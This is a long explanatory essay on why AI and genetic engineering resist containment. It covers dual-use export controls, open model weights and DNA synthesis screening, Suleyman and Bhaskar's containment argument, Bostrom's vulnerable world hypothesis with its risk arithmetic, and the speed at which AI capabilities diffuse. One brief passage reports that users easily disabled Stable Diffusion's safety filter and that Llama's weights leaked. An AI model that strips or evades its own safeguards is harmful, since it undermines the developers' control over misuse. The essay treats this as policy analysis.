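# Why general-purpose AI and genetic engineering are hard to control once they spread

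## What are dual-use technologies, and what would it mean to control them?

A dual-use technology has both civilian uses and uses in weapons or attacks. Nuclear reactors, encryption software and large aircraft are old examples. Artificial intelligence (AI) and genetic engineering, the deliberate alteration of an organism's DNA, are newer ones. Doctors, manufacturers and researchers use both, and the same tools could help someone break into computer networks or spread disease. Governments have tried to limit who can put such technologies to dangerous uses by licensing exports, guarding materials and restricting research, with mixed results. AI and genetic engineering look hard to control because much of what matters in each is information that people can copy, and so many people have good reasons to want it.

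According to *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), export-control officials usually call a technology "dual-use" if it has both military and civilian uses, while wider debates apply the term to anything with a benign purpose and a harmful one that its developers never intended. The wider meaning includes even kitchen knives, but the military one leaves out use by criminals and terrorists, so the definition above covers attacks by anyone.

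The European Union, for example, controls exports of dual-use items. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the EU's summary of its own regulation, lists items ranging from nuclear materials to computers, lasers and navigation equipment, and includes software and technology as well as goods. Exporters who want a licence must tell the authorities who will use the item and for what, because inspecting the item often does not reveal this.

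### When the civilian and military versions are the same

Encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, is the clearest case of a dual-use technology. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, begin with easier cases. A fighter jet is plainly military. The Boeing 707 was a civilian airliner, but Western air forces used its derivatives as cargo planes, tankers and intelligence platforms. The US government let Boeing export it anyway, as a business necessity, and judged such sales by how the goods were configured and who was buying them.

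Officials first tried to sort encryption products by strength, much as they might sort guns by calibre, since hunters own small arms and only armies own artillery. This failed because a bank that moves a billion dollars electronically needs encryption good enough for a top-secret message. Diffie and Landau call the two systems indistinguishable, and both run on ordinary office computers. Officials could still identify equipment built for military communication protocols or ruggedized for the field, but they could not sort most commercial products this way, so a rule strict enough to deny good encryption to a foreign army also denied it to a foreign bank.

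AI models raise the same difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, checks whether they can find vulnerabilities in computer code. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a dual-use skill, because a defender looking for flaws to repair and an attacker looking for a way in carry out the same search. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with earlier targets of arms control and rates AI's civilian and military uses as inseparable. It rates those of nuclear technology as slightly easier to separate, since outsiders can observe some uranium enrichment. These ratings are one author's judgement, though the encryption case supports the reasoning behind them.

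### General-purpose technologies

Nuclear technology is dual-use, but few firms need it. A general-purpose technology, by contrast, spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it, as the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described it in 1995. Steam engines and semiconductors are standard examples. Because these technologies are so widely used, every restriction on them affects many legitimate users.

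AI meets the three marks fairly well. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, tested generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, against each of them. Their sources disagree on adoption. A US Census Bureau survey found about 17 per cent of firms using AI of any kind in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey reported 88 per cent in November 2025. Much of the gap probably comes from the samples, since McKinsey's is heavy with large corporations. Use among American workers was already broad by late 2025, when half had used AI at work, but only 13 per cent used it daily. The evidence of improvement is stronger. A $349 graphics processor, the type of chip on which developers train and run AI models, delivered 0.3 trillion calculations per second in 2007, while a $299 one delivered 15.1 trillion in 2024. The further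 inventions Baily and colleagues cite include coding assistants, robot control systems and software agents that carry out tasks on their own. They call the overall evidence "suggestive". The OECD's *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* is similarly careful, concluding that generative AI has considerable potential to qualify as a general-purpose technology.

Genetic engineering has a longer record than general-purpose AI but fits the definition of a general-purpose technology less neatly. Its founding technique, recombinant DNA, joins genetic material from different sources, and Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer received a patent on it in 1980. *An empirical test for general purpose technology* (Feldman and Yoon, 2012) compared patents associated with the Cohen–Boyer patents with a control group of similar origin, and judged recombinant DNA a credible candidate for a general-purpose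 technology. *The spatial diffusion and adoption of rDNA methods* followed the technique from the San Francisco Bay area to other American cities and found that geographical, social and intellectual closeness all influenced who adopted it. Software spreads differently, because it can reach strangers on other continents the day it is released.

Genetic engineering falls short on the first mark, use across most of the economy. It is well established in medicine and agriculture, but much of its use in chemicals and manufacturing is still only a promise. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Biotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (2026) describes biotechnology as "emerging" as a general-purpose technology. The 2023 Review had noted that many first-generation companies in synthetic biology, the branch that applies engineering methods to living things, struggled or worse. Hanson and de Lorenzo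 (2023), in *Synthetic Biology*, ask whether biologists yet know enough to design life processes at all, and point out that cells are unlike circuit boards. Production is another obstacle. According to *The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology*, only a few US companies have fermentation capacity of 100,000 litres or more, the threshold for commercial scale. These obstacles limit the industry, but they are a poor guide to how hard misuse would be, since an attacker does not need to produce at commercial scale or make a profit.

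### Model weights and made-to-order DNA

An AI model spreads as a file containing an enormous set of numbers, called weights. A developer trains the model by adjusting the weights until the model's outputs are good. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that the weights capture what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model without its developer.

Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service. The weights stay on the developer's machines, so the developer can filter requests, keep records, close accounts or retire the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and change the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that releasing weights is irreversible. Researchers can adapt an open-weight model, but others can also remove its safeguards. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung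 and Hazell, 2023) notes that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator, could disable its safety filter with trivial effort. But open weights also spread power beyond a few companies and allow outside safety research, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones.

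Genetic engineering also involves files, but someone has to make the physical DNA they describe. A researcher who wants a particular stretch of DNA sends its sequence to a synthesis company. The company sees the order and the customer's name, and can refuse. If it accepts, it builds the molecule chemically and mails it back. Some laboratories make DNA on their own machines instead. Either way, the researcher gets a small amount of material and still needs a laboratory, other supplies and a good deal of skill to do anything with it.

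### Diffusion, proliferation and containment

Diffusion is the spread of a technology to more users, for any purpose, while proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who could misuse it. A hospital that adopts an AI model to draft letters adds to diffusion. Proliferation occurs if a criminal gang acquires a model, possibly the same one, that can break into the hospital's network. Diffusion makes proliferation easier but doesn't guarantee it, because having a tool doesn't necessarily mean being able to do harm with it. Governments generally want plenty of diffusion and very little proliferation, but they have trouble getting one without the other when the civilian and dangerous versions of a technology are identical.

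Containment means keeping the power to limit, direct or withdraw a technology. A developer keeps that power over a closed AI model, at least while the model is secure, but gives up most of it by releasing the weights. Containment often relies on a choke point, a step in making or using a technology that few suppliers control and others cannot easily bypass. In AI, the usual choke point is the advanced chip. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) observes that in AI, nonproliferation (keeping a dangerous capability out of most hands) has typically meant controls on chips.

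### Four points at which control can act

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from invention to damage into five steps: someone develops a capability, it becomes available to users, a user does something dangerous with it, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. If the last two steps are combined, control can act at four points: development, access, use and the resulting harm.

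Controls on development aim to prevent a dangerous capability from being created, or to make it weaker. OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for DALL-E 2, its image generator, so that the model would be worse at producing them. In biology, a research institution can review a proposed experiment for possible misuse and reject it before it starts. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends such reviews, among other safeguards, for AI-assisted science. Controls on development work best when there are few developers. But Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 29 organisations had already trained models using more computing power than OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its leading model in 2020.

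Access controls limit who can use a capability without eliminating it. An AI company can keep its models' weights private and check its customers' identities. A DNA synthesis company can screen orders and customers. Such controls can fail quickly when they protect a file. Meta offered its Llama model to researchers on request, and within a week someone had leaked it online.

The next stage at which controls can apply is use. A person who has the tool usually needs other things as well, and those may be easier to guard. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of AI-written propaganda, which needs social media accounts that look authentic; a platform can demand proof of identity or charge a small fee. For biology, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* proposes that a human must authorise any high-risk experiment and that automated laboratories have physical safety locks independent of the software.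 The threat of prosecution also works at this stage, because it is meant to deter people before they begin.

The last point is the harm itself. If an attacker uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff, the company can train employees to spot them, limit its most sensitive files to very few people, and plant false documents for a thief to find. The equivalent in biology is detecting an outbreak and responding with vaccines. One proposal in the Stanford Emerging Technology Review is to connect DNA synthesizers to the internet, so that researchers could distribute vaccines around the world faster than a pandemic spreads. The same passage warns that these machines, if mismanaged, could give many people access to the means of bioterrorism, so a defence at the fourth point can weaken control at the second.

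Controls on development and access tend to restrict legitimate users along with attackers. A model without knowledge of virology is less useful to a would-be attacker, but also to students and to scientists who fight disease. Anderljung and Hazell call this the misuse-use tradeoff, and accept restrictions on capabilities where the potential harm is high, other measures are insufficient and a targeted restriction is available. Controls on use and harm mostly leave legitimate users alone, but they take effect later, when there is less time to correct a mistake.

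### Who the control is meant to stop, and what counts as success

The four points apply differently to different actors. A state can train its own scientists, build its own laboratories and use its intelligence services to get whatever it lacks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* doubts that corporate security would withstand a well-resourced state, though it adds that a state which steals a secret may then guard it against everyone else. Companies are easier to control because they have customers, assets and lawyers, and a licence requirement usually binds them. Criminal and terrorist groups ignore licences but often depend on suppliers who comply with them. Individuals have the least money and expertise, so cost and difficulty hold them back most, and they gain most when someone else does the expensive part and gives away the result. *The Tragedy of Productivity* describes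 high barriers at the frontier of AI, and lower, falling barriers to copying what already exists. A control on large chip purchases may therefore slow a state or a company while doing nothing about a person with a downloaded model. A customer check at a DNA company may stop that person but barely inconvenience a state.

Success can mean preventing the actors in question from ever obtaining the capability or doing harm with it. It can also mean delaying them, which is worthwhile if defenders use the time, or leaving fewer capable actors than there would otherwise have been, even if the strongest get through. Whether a control succeeded can depend on which measure is used. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) says that American export controls on encryption failed, since the knowledge spread anyway and the government had largely dismantled the rules by 2000. Diffie and Landau call the same rules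 "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of encryption, abroad and at home. Both descriptions are fair, because the controls delayed the spread of strong encryption but did not prevent it. The delay also affected ordinary businesses trying to protect themselves.

Delay and numbers are also hard to measure, because someone has to estimate what would have happened without the control. American officials did not have to make that estimate while encryption was classed as a munition. They could bar an export they judged militarily imprudent even if the buyer could get something similar elsewhere. For goods classed as dual-use, they had to consider whether foreign suppliers were ready to supply a substitute.

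## Why would powerful technologies spread faster than governments can respond?

The best-known argument that AI and genetic engineering will escape control is in *The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar. Suleyman has helped build AI himself, as a co-founder of DeepMind and later as chief executive of Microsoft AI. He and Bhaskar define the "containment problem" as the tendency of technologies to spread widely and then have effects that nobody can predict or control. Other writers had already made parts of the argument. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described how societies discover a technology's harms too late to prevent them easily. The legal scholar Gary Marchant has argued that law changes too slowly to keep up with technology, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has asked what would happen if destroying a city became easy.

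Put together, the argument runs:

1. Useful technologies become cheaper and easier to use, and so they spread.
2. AI and genetic engineering have features that make them harder to contain than earlier technologies.
3. States, companies and researchers have strong reasons to keep developing them.
4. While a technology is young and easy to control, nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time people know, control has become expensive.
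5. Laws and regulators adapt more slowly than the technology changes.
6. Once enough people can cause a disaster, one of them probably will.

Conclusion: unless governments do something out of the ordinary, dangerous capabilities will reach people willing to use them before effective controls exist.

Suleyman and Bhaskar write that containing these technologies looks impossible, but they would like to be proved wrong and say that it must be possible.

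### Premise 1: useful technologies spread

Suleyman and Bhaskar call this a "seemingly immutable law" and apply it to almost every foundational technology, from ploughs to phones. In their review of the book, also titled *The Coming Wave*, Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025) accept that falling costs drive innovation at least as much as scientific breakthroughs do. Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force, in a more critical review with the same title in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, reports that Suleyman and Bhaskar count 24 earlier general-purpose technologies that spread across the world.

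All 24 technologies on the list spread, but that doesn't show whether governments can hold technologies back, because people call a technology foundational after it has spread. Economists also make wide use part of the definition of a general-purpose technology. A fair test would include technologies that stayed confined. Nuclear weapons are the obvious candidate, since only nine states had them more than seventy years after Hiroshima.

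Perhaps useful technologies spread unless they require a scarce material or a difficult process. A nuclear weapon requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make, whereas anyone who has a model's weights or a DNA sequence can copy them. This is easier to defend than the claim that useful technologies always spread, but someone has to check each technology for such an obstacle.

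Suleyman and Bhaskar write that expansion is technology's "inherent nature", but some scholars also object to treating it as a law. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* criticizes influential people for routinely describing AI as an independent force, although academic specialists think societies shape their technologies. The two views are compatible if expansion is only a default that people can override by making sacrifices.

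### Premise 2: four features make the new technologies harder to contain

"Omni-use" is Suleyman and Bhaskar's word for extreme generality. *AI's Wave*, a largely critical review by Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs in Issues in Science and Technology (2024), treats this idea as part of their book's main analytical contribution. Any general-purpose technology is harder to contain because restrictions also fall on its many legitimate users.

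"Hyper-evolution" means that a technology improves so fast that rules cover a version nobody uses any more. "Asymmetry" means that a small group can have a disproportionately large effect. According to SuperSummary's study guide, the book's example is a band of Ukrainian software engineers, drone hobbyists and soldiers who attached small explosives to drones in 2022 and helped to turn back a Russian force. "Autonomy" means that systems increasingly act without a person directing each step, so controlling people is no longer enough to control what happens.

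AI fits this description better than genetic engineering, which has a narrower range of uses and slower, more expensive production. Asymmetry can also favour defenders. The Ukrainian volunteers were defending a state against an invading army, and the same cheap drones would have been useful to either side. Autonomy matters for accidents at least as much as for deliberate misuse, so it adds a separate danger and is weak evidence that dangerous tools will reach dangerous people.

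Worley thinks the book overstates the threat by dwelling on worst cases and neglecting how people adapt to a technology step by step. Suleyman and Bhaskar answer that each catastrophe may be unlikely, but even a slim chance of an engineered pandemic deserves urgent attention. That is reasonable, though how much attention it deserves depends on how slim the chance is, which they don't estimate.

They are also too quick to explain disagreement psychologically. Suleyman describes a seminar at which a professor claimed that a single person probably already had the capacity to kill a billion people. Others protested that a disease that could do this must be difficult to create and that controls must exist. Suleyman attributes their response to "pessimism aversion", a reluctance to face dark possibilities. He may be right about their motives, but those motives have no bearing on how difficult such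 a disease is to create.

### Premise 3: nobody has a reason to stop

Suleyman and Bhaskar name three incentives that drive the spread of powerful technologies: competition between states, very large financial rewards, and an open research culture across many institutions. They doubt that any state or company would voluntarily give up such valuable technologies, and add that societies which stop innovating have tended to be unstable.

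Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), shows how competition can lead people to accept a danger they recognise. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom imagines that they had instead left a 1 per cent chance of destroying all life, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. The leaders of the American bomb project would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would not wait. Bostrom also suggests that half the world's population might do something slightly harmful for a gain of less than 1 per cent of annual income, even if the combined harm devastated civilisation. The figure is a guess, but people have needed little incentive to burn coal, which does this kind of cumulative harm.

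Khooshabeh and Underwood reply that rivalry between states is a choice and governments could choose détente. This is difficult because they have to choose it together. Bostrom points to the Cold War, when both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars by disarming, but decades of negotiation produced only limited reductions.

An incentive to develop a technology is not always an incentive to spread it. A company can make money from an AI model by keeping it closed and charging for access, and a state that builds a better weapon usually keeps it secret. Open research culture spreads knowledge directly, while rivalry and profit do so indirectly by increasing the number of developers, any of whom may publish, sell or lose what they have made.

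### Premise 4: knowledge comes late and control comes early

Collingridge's dilemma is that while a technology is young enough to control, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. Once the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

A technology becomes harder to change as other things come to depend on it, which Collingridge called entrenchment. In one of his examples, energy planners build extra power stations in case demand grows. Consumers get used to plentiful electricity and use more of it, and the growth in demand then appears to confirm the forecast. After a few rounds, investing in efficiency looks riskier than building another power station. Competition makes entrenchment worse because rival firms concentrate on improving the established design and stop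 looking for alternatives.

Governments have less time to control an open-weight AI model than they have with most earlier technologies. Cars and power stations take decades to become entrenched, and a government can still change course in the meantime. A developer who releases a model's weights gives up control on the first day, before anyone depends on the model and before its users have discovered everything it can do.

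*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the dilemma as resting on the normal sequence in which a society meets a new technology and then its effects, but sometimes the warning comes first. Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tried to persuade colleagues not to publish on it years before anyone built a bomb. Suleyman and Bhaskar can already describe AI-assisted cyberattacks and engineered pandemics in general terms. Governments therefore have some idea of the harms, but they lack agreement about how likely those harms are and a willingness to pay for prevention before they occur.

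To solve the dilemma, Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring those with low fixed costs, and continuing to look for mistakes after making a decision. From studies of high-rise housing, nuclear power, irrigation schemes and the space shuttle, he concluded that big, expensive, slow-to-build systems are the hardest to correct. He therefore favoured many small units over a few large ones.

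Collingridge's advice conflicts with Bostrom's. To reduce the risk of biological attack, Bostrom would rather have a few closely monitored companies supply DNA than let anyone buy a synthesis machine. Small, scattered power units make it easier for a society to change how it generates electricity, but scattered synthesis machines make it harder to stop one dangerous user. A government that focuses on the collective mistakes that worried Collingridge will probably have to neglect the individual malice that worries Bostrom in this case, and vice versa.

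### Premise 5: the law cannot keep up

The "pacing problem" is the gap between the speed of technological change and the speed of law. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) is a book about this problem. In its introduction, Andrew Askland summarises Marchant's chapter, which argues that computing power and biological knowledge have grown exponentially while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to react. In one of Marchant's examples, the US Congress tied certain legal requirements to an air pollution standard for ozone and made no allowance for changes in the standard, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically.

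This is an odd example, because the legislators overlooked their own timetable rather than falling behind a technology. Better drafting would have prevented the problem. Marchant's proposed remedies are also institutional, and include faster rule-making, specialised courts, laws that expire unless legislators renew them, and broad principles in place of detailed rules. If these would work, much of the gap comes from weak institutions and not from the technology.

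Governments can move quickly when they want to. In his foreword to the book, Peter French recalls the Luddites, English textile workers who began breaking machines in November 1811 and destroyed about 1,100 in three months. During their campaign, which lasted little more than a year, the government made machine-breaking a hanging offence and sent in the army. It did much less for the people who had lost their livelihoods to the machines, which suggests that how fast a government responds depends partly on whose interests are at stake.

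Better institutions would not completely close the gap between how fast technologies spread and how fast governments respond. Askland notes that law is useful because it is predictable and applies broadly, and a rule rewritten for every new AI model would be neither predictable nor broad. Agreements between countries take even longer. Governments have to explain why a treaty is necessary, negotiate it, write it and win over the countries that refuse to sign. Bostrom observes that by the time the last country agrees, an earlier supporter may have changed its mind. Domestic reform won't fix these delays, which matter most for technologies that cross borders as files.

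The law does not have to keep pace with every new technology. A rule against breaking into other people's computers still applies when someone invents a new way to do it. The pacing problem is most serious when a government has to act before any harm occurs, because it then needs to know which new capability is dangerous and who has it.

### Premise 6: with enough people, someone will do it

In Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, Szilard discovers that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. He wants to keep this secret, but he can't persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. If the government bans nuclear physics, the physicists who lose their jobs will wonder what the secret is, and some will work it out. Scientists abroad will discover it independently. The government can't confiscate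 the ingredients, because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live without electricity under constant surveillance.

Real nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make, which Bostrom attributes to luck. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three things characterise that condition:

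- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts before they happen.
- The world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems when vital national interests are involved.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

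A technology that is harder to use can be just as dangerous if it is more destructive. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, but a single success would be catastrophic if the same effort could release a disease that killed billions.

### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose that N people can each cause a disaster, and that each has an independent probability p of doing so in a given year. The probability that a particular person does not is 1 − p. The probability that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so the yearly risk is:

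1 − (1 − p)^N

If each person independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of acting in a given year, the chance that at least one person acts that year is 9.5 per cent in a group of 100 and 63 per cent in a group of 1,000. Over two years, the chance for the larger group rises to 86 per cent. Bostrom writes in a note that, as the number of independent actors increases, the probability that at least one of them acts approaches one.

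The value of p used here, each person's chance of causing a disaster in a given year, is only an illustration. When p is small, the risk of at least one disaster a year depends almost entirely on the number of people with the means (N) multiplied by p, which is the expected number of disasters a year. If one person in a million would cause a disaster in a given year, the risk reaches 63 per cent when a million people have the means.

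Screening is more useful when the risk is concentrated in a few people. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 each have a 0.1 probability of doing it and the other 990 would never do it. The average probability is still 0.001, and the total risk barely changes, at 65 per cent. Identifying and stopping five of the ten would reduce the risk to 41 per cent, while removing five people from a group who all have the same probability would leave it at 63 per cent. Bostrom therefore sees a use for screening laboratory staff in the first years of a dangerous biological technology, when only specialists can use it.

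Uncertainty about p makes a larger difference. Imagine a 90 per cent chance that nobody would ever attack, and a 10 per cent chance that everyone's yearly probability of attacking is 0.01. The average is again 0.001, but the risk of an attack is only about 10 per cent in the first year and hardly rises afterwards. Putting an average guess into the formula can therefore exaggerate the danger considerably. Assuming that people act independently can understate it, since one attack would, Bostrom expects, make others more likely by giving people the idea.

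Many attempts would fail. If p is the probability of an attempt and only one attempt in ten succeeds, the risk with 1,000 people falls from 63 to 9.5 per cent. It returns to 63 per cent when 10,000 people have access, so a constant failure rate only delays the problem. Defences that improve as access spreads could keep the risk down. The last column below shows the risk if the success rate falls tenfold with each tenfold increase in access, starting from a 100 per cent success rate with 100 people.

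| People with access | Every attempt succeeds | One attempt in ten succeeds | Defences improve in step with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

If defences improve faster than access spreads, the risk falls even as the technology becomes common, but it rises if they improve more slowly. So the sixth premise holds only if some people would attempt a disaster, a fair share of them would succeed, and defenders cannot keep up. Bostrom has some evidence that people who would attempt one exist, since the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Two groups are too few to give a value for p, and their efforts are better evidence of the will to do harm than of the chance of success.

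### Surveillance and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. The first is to stop developing technology, which he thinks is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. He does favour avoiding particular lines of research.

The second approach is to change what people want. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many such people a disaster would take. It might take hundreds with one technology and a single person with another. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning four powers of ten, halving the number of willing people helps only when the number needed lies between half the original number and the full number, which is about 8 per cent of the range.

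That leaves preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom's example of preventive policing is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software flags suspicious activity, and officers review the flagged activity and intervene. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Global governance is also necessary, because an attack on everyone else could come from a single state that refused to monitor its citizens. It would also have to restrain states themselves. Bostrom thinks the world might need to build these capacities in advance, since an attack could come with only hours or days of warning.

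Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion or let a majority crush unpopular opinions, and that a world government in the wrong hands might never permit an alternative. He leaves open whether the benefits would outweigh these dangers. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that anyone who looks for new benefits of stronger government should look equally hard for new dangers. The many-actors calculation points to one such danger. If thousands of officials can abuse the surveillance system, one of them probably will. Bostrom proposes requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the system, which would help against a rogue official but less against a government that controls all of those bodies.

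Suleyman and Bhaskar propose ten milder steps, including more safety research, audits, export controls and treaties. Worley calls most of them grandiose and largely unattainable. Mitcham and Fuchs criticize the call for an "Apollo program" on AI safety. They argue that landing on the moon was a hard problem with a clear goal, while making AI safe worldwide is more like ending poverty, which is as much a social problem as a technical one. Khooshabeh and Underwood think the book relies too heavily on the nation-state, since no country could contain these technologies alone.

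These criticisms don't refute the book's diagnosis, and if its remedies really are unattainable, the containment problem is worse than the book suggests. They also hold the remedies to a high standard, because a measure that fails to contain a technology may still slow it down. Suleyman writes that "buying time in an era of hyperevolution is invaluable". By the calculation above, time is valuable if defenders use it to reduce the success rate faster than access grows. Bostrom calls this approach differential technological development, and recommends slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. For example, he would discourage research that makes uranium easier to enrich and put more effort into detecting disease outbreaks.

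## How quickly do new capabilities become cheap and widely available?

A delay helps only if defenders have time to use it before a capability spreads from the few organisations that can first afford it to everyone else. With AI, others can catch up by training their own model, which gets cheaper every year, or by downloading one that somebody else has paid to train. On past trends, a group with a hundredth of the leader's budget could train an equal model three to five years after the leader. The wait for an equal model to download has recently been months.

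### Falling costs help the leaders too

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of calculations, called compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains what happens as compute becomes cheaper and developers learn to use less of it. Between 2006 and 2021, the number of calculations a dollar bought on the chips used for AI doubled roughly every two years. Algorithms improved faster. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, halved every nine months.

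In their notation, an investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b* = f_h(*i*), where f_h stands for the price and speed of the hardware. That budget yields a model with performance *p* = f_a(*b*), where f_a stands for the quality of the algorithms. So *p* = f_a(f_h(*i*)). Both functions improve over time, which has two consequences:

- **Access effect:** a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
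- **Performance effect:** a given budget buys a better model each year. This is as true for the richest developer as for the poorest.

Because of the performance effect, the biggest spenders can stay ahead even as their old capabilities spread to everyone else. They are likely to be the first to develop a dangerous capability, and it may surprise them. Performance on narrow measures such as next-word prediction improves smoothly, but a practical ability such as solving coding problems can appear abruptly. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments should watch the largest developers closely and prepare before others catch up.

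The leaders' advantage shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can hardly do better. Some kinds of misuse probably have a ceiling too. A model that can break into a badly defended network is just as useful to an attacker after a better model appears. But the network's owner may be able to use the better model to find and repair the flaws first. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in cybersecurity, but warn that biotechnology may greatly favour attackers even if defenders have superior models.

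In the basic model, everyone is assumed to have enough data and to benefit equally from better methods. In practice, the leaders keep some methods secret and employ many of the best researchers. They have also raised their spending faster than others, and the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months after 2010. All of this should widen the gap between the leaders and everyone else.

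### How long a smaller budget should take

Suppose the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every *h* months, and the leader gets there first by spending *B* dollars. After *t* months the same result costs *B* / 2^(*t*/*h*). A developer with only 1/*R* of the leader's budget can afford it once 2^(*t*/*h*) equals *R*, so the wait is:

*t* = *h* × log2(*R*)

Here log2(*R*) is the number of times the leader's cost has to halve before the smaller budget covers it. If *R* is 100, the cost has to halve about 6.6 times. If it halves every eight months, the smaller developer can afford the same capability about 53 months after the leader.

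In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms alone halve the compute needed for a given language-model performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. If the price of each calculation also halves every two years, the two rates add (1/8 + 1/24 = 1/6) and the cost in dollars halves every six months. The wait at *R* = 100 then falls to about 40 months, or 27 to 59 months across the plausible range.

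Actual prices fit this reasonably well. The fall from $1,000 to $5 in four years means the price halved every 6.3 months on average. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which would mean the cost halved every 7.2 months.

| Leader's budget compared with the follower's | Wait if cost halves every 6 months | Wait if cost halves every 8 months |
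|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 8 months |
| 10 times | 20 months | 27 months |
| 100 times | 40 months | 53 months |
| 1,000 times | 60 months | 80 months |

Each time the leader's budget doubles relative to a follower's, the follower's wait grows by *h* months. So if leaders keep increasing their spending and a follower does not, the follower can expect to wait longer for each new capability than for the last.

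### How far open-weight models trail in general ability

The wait is shorter if a developer with a large budget releases its model's weights. Several groups have measured this delay by comparing the best open-weight models with earlier closed ones. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models had trailed by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

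The gap varies widely around that average. DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese open-weight model, matched OpenAI's GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release. It scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, but Epoch AI counted this as a match because the difference was within the margin of error. Yet in 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

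In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag again with a different method and got an average of four months. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it recalculated the scores many times from resampled test results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it won at least 5 per cent of these comparisons. The four-month result is weak evidence that the gap had widened since October, because the method had changed and the new figure is well within the earlier interval.

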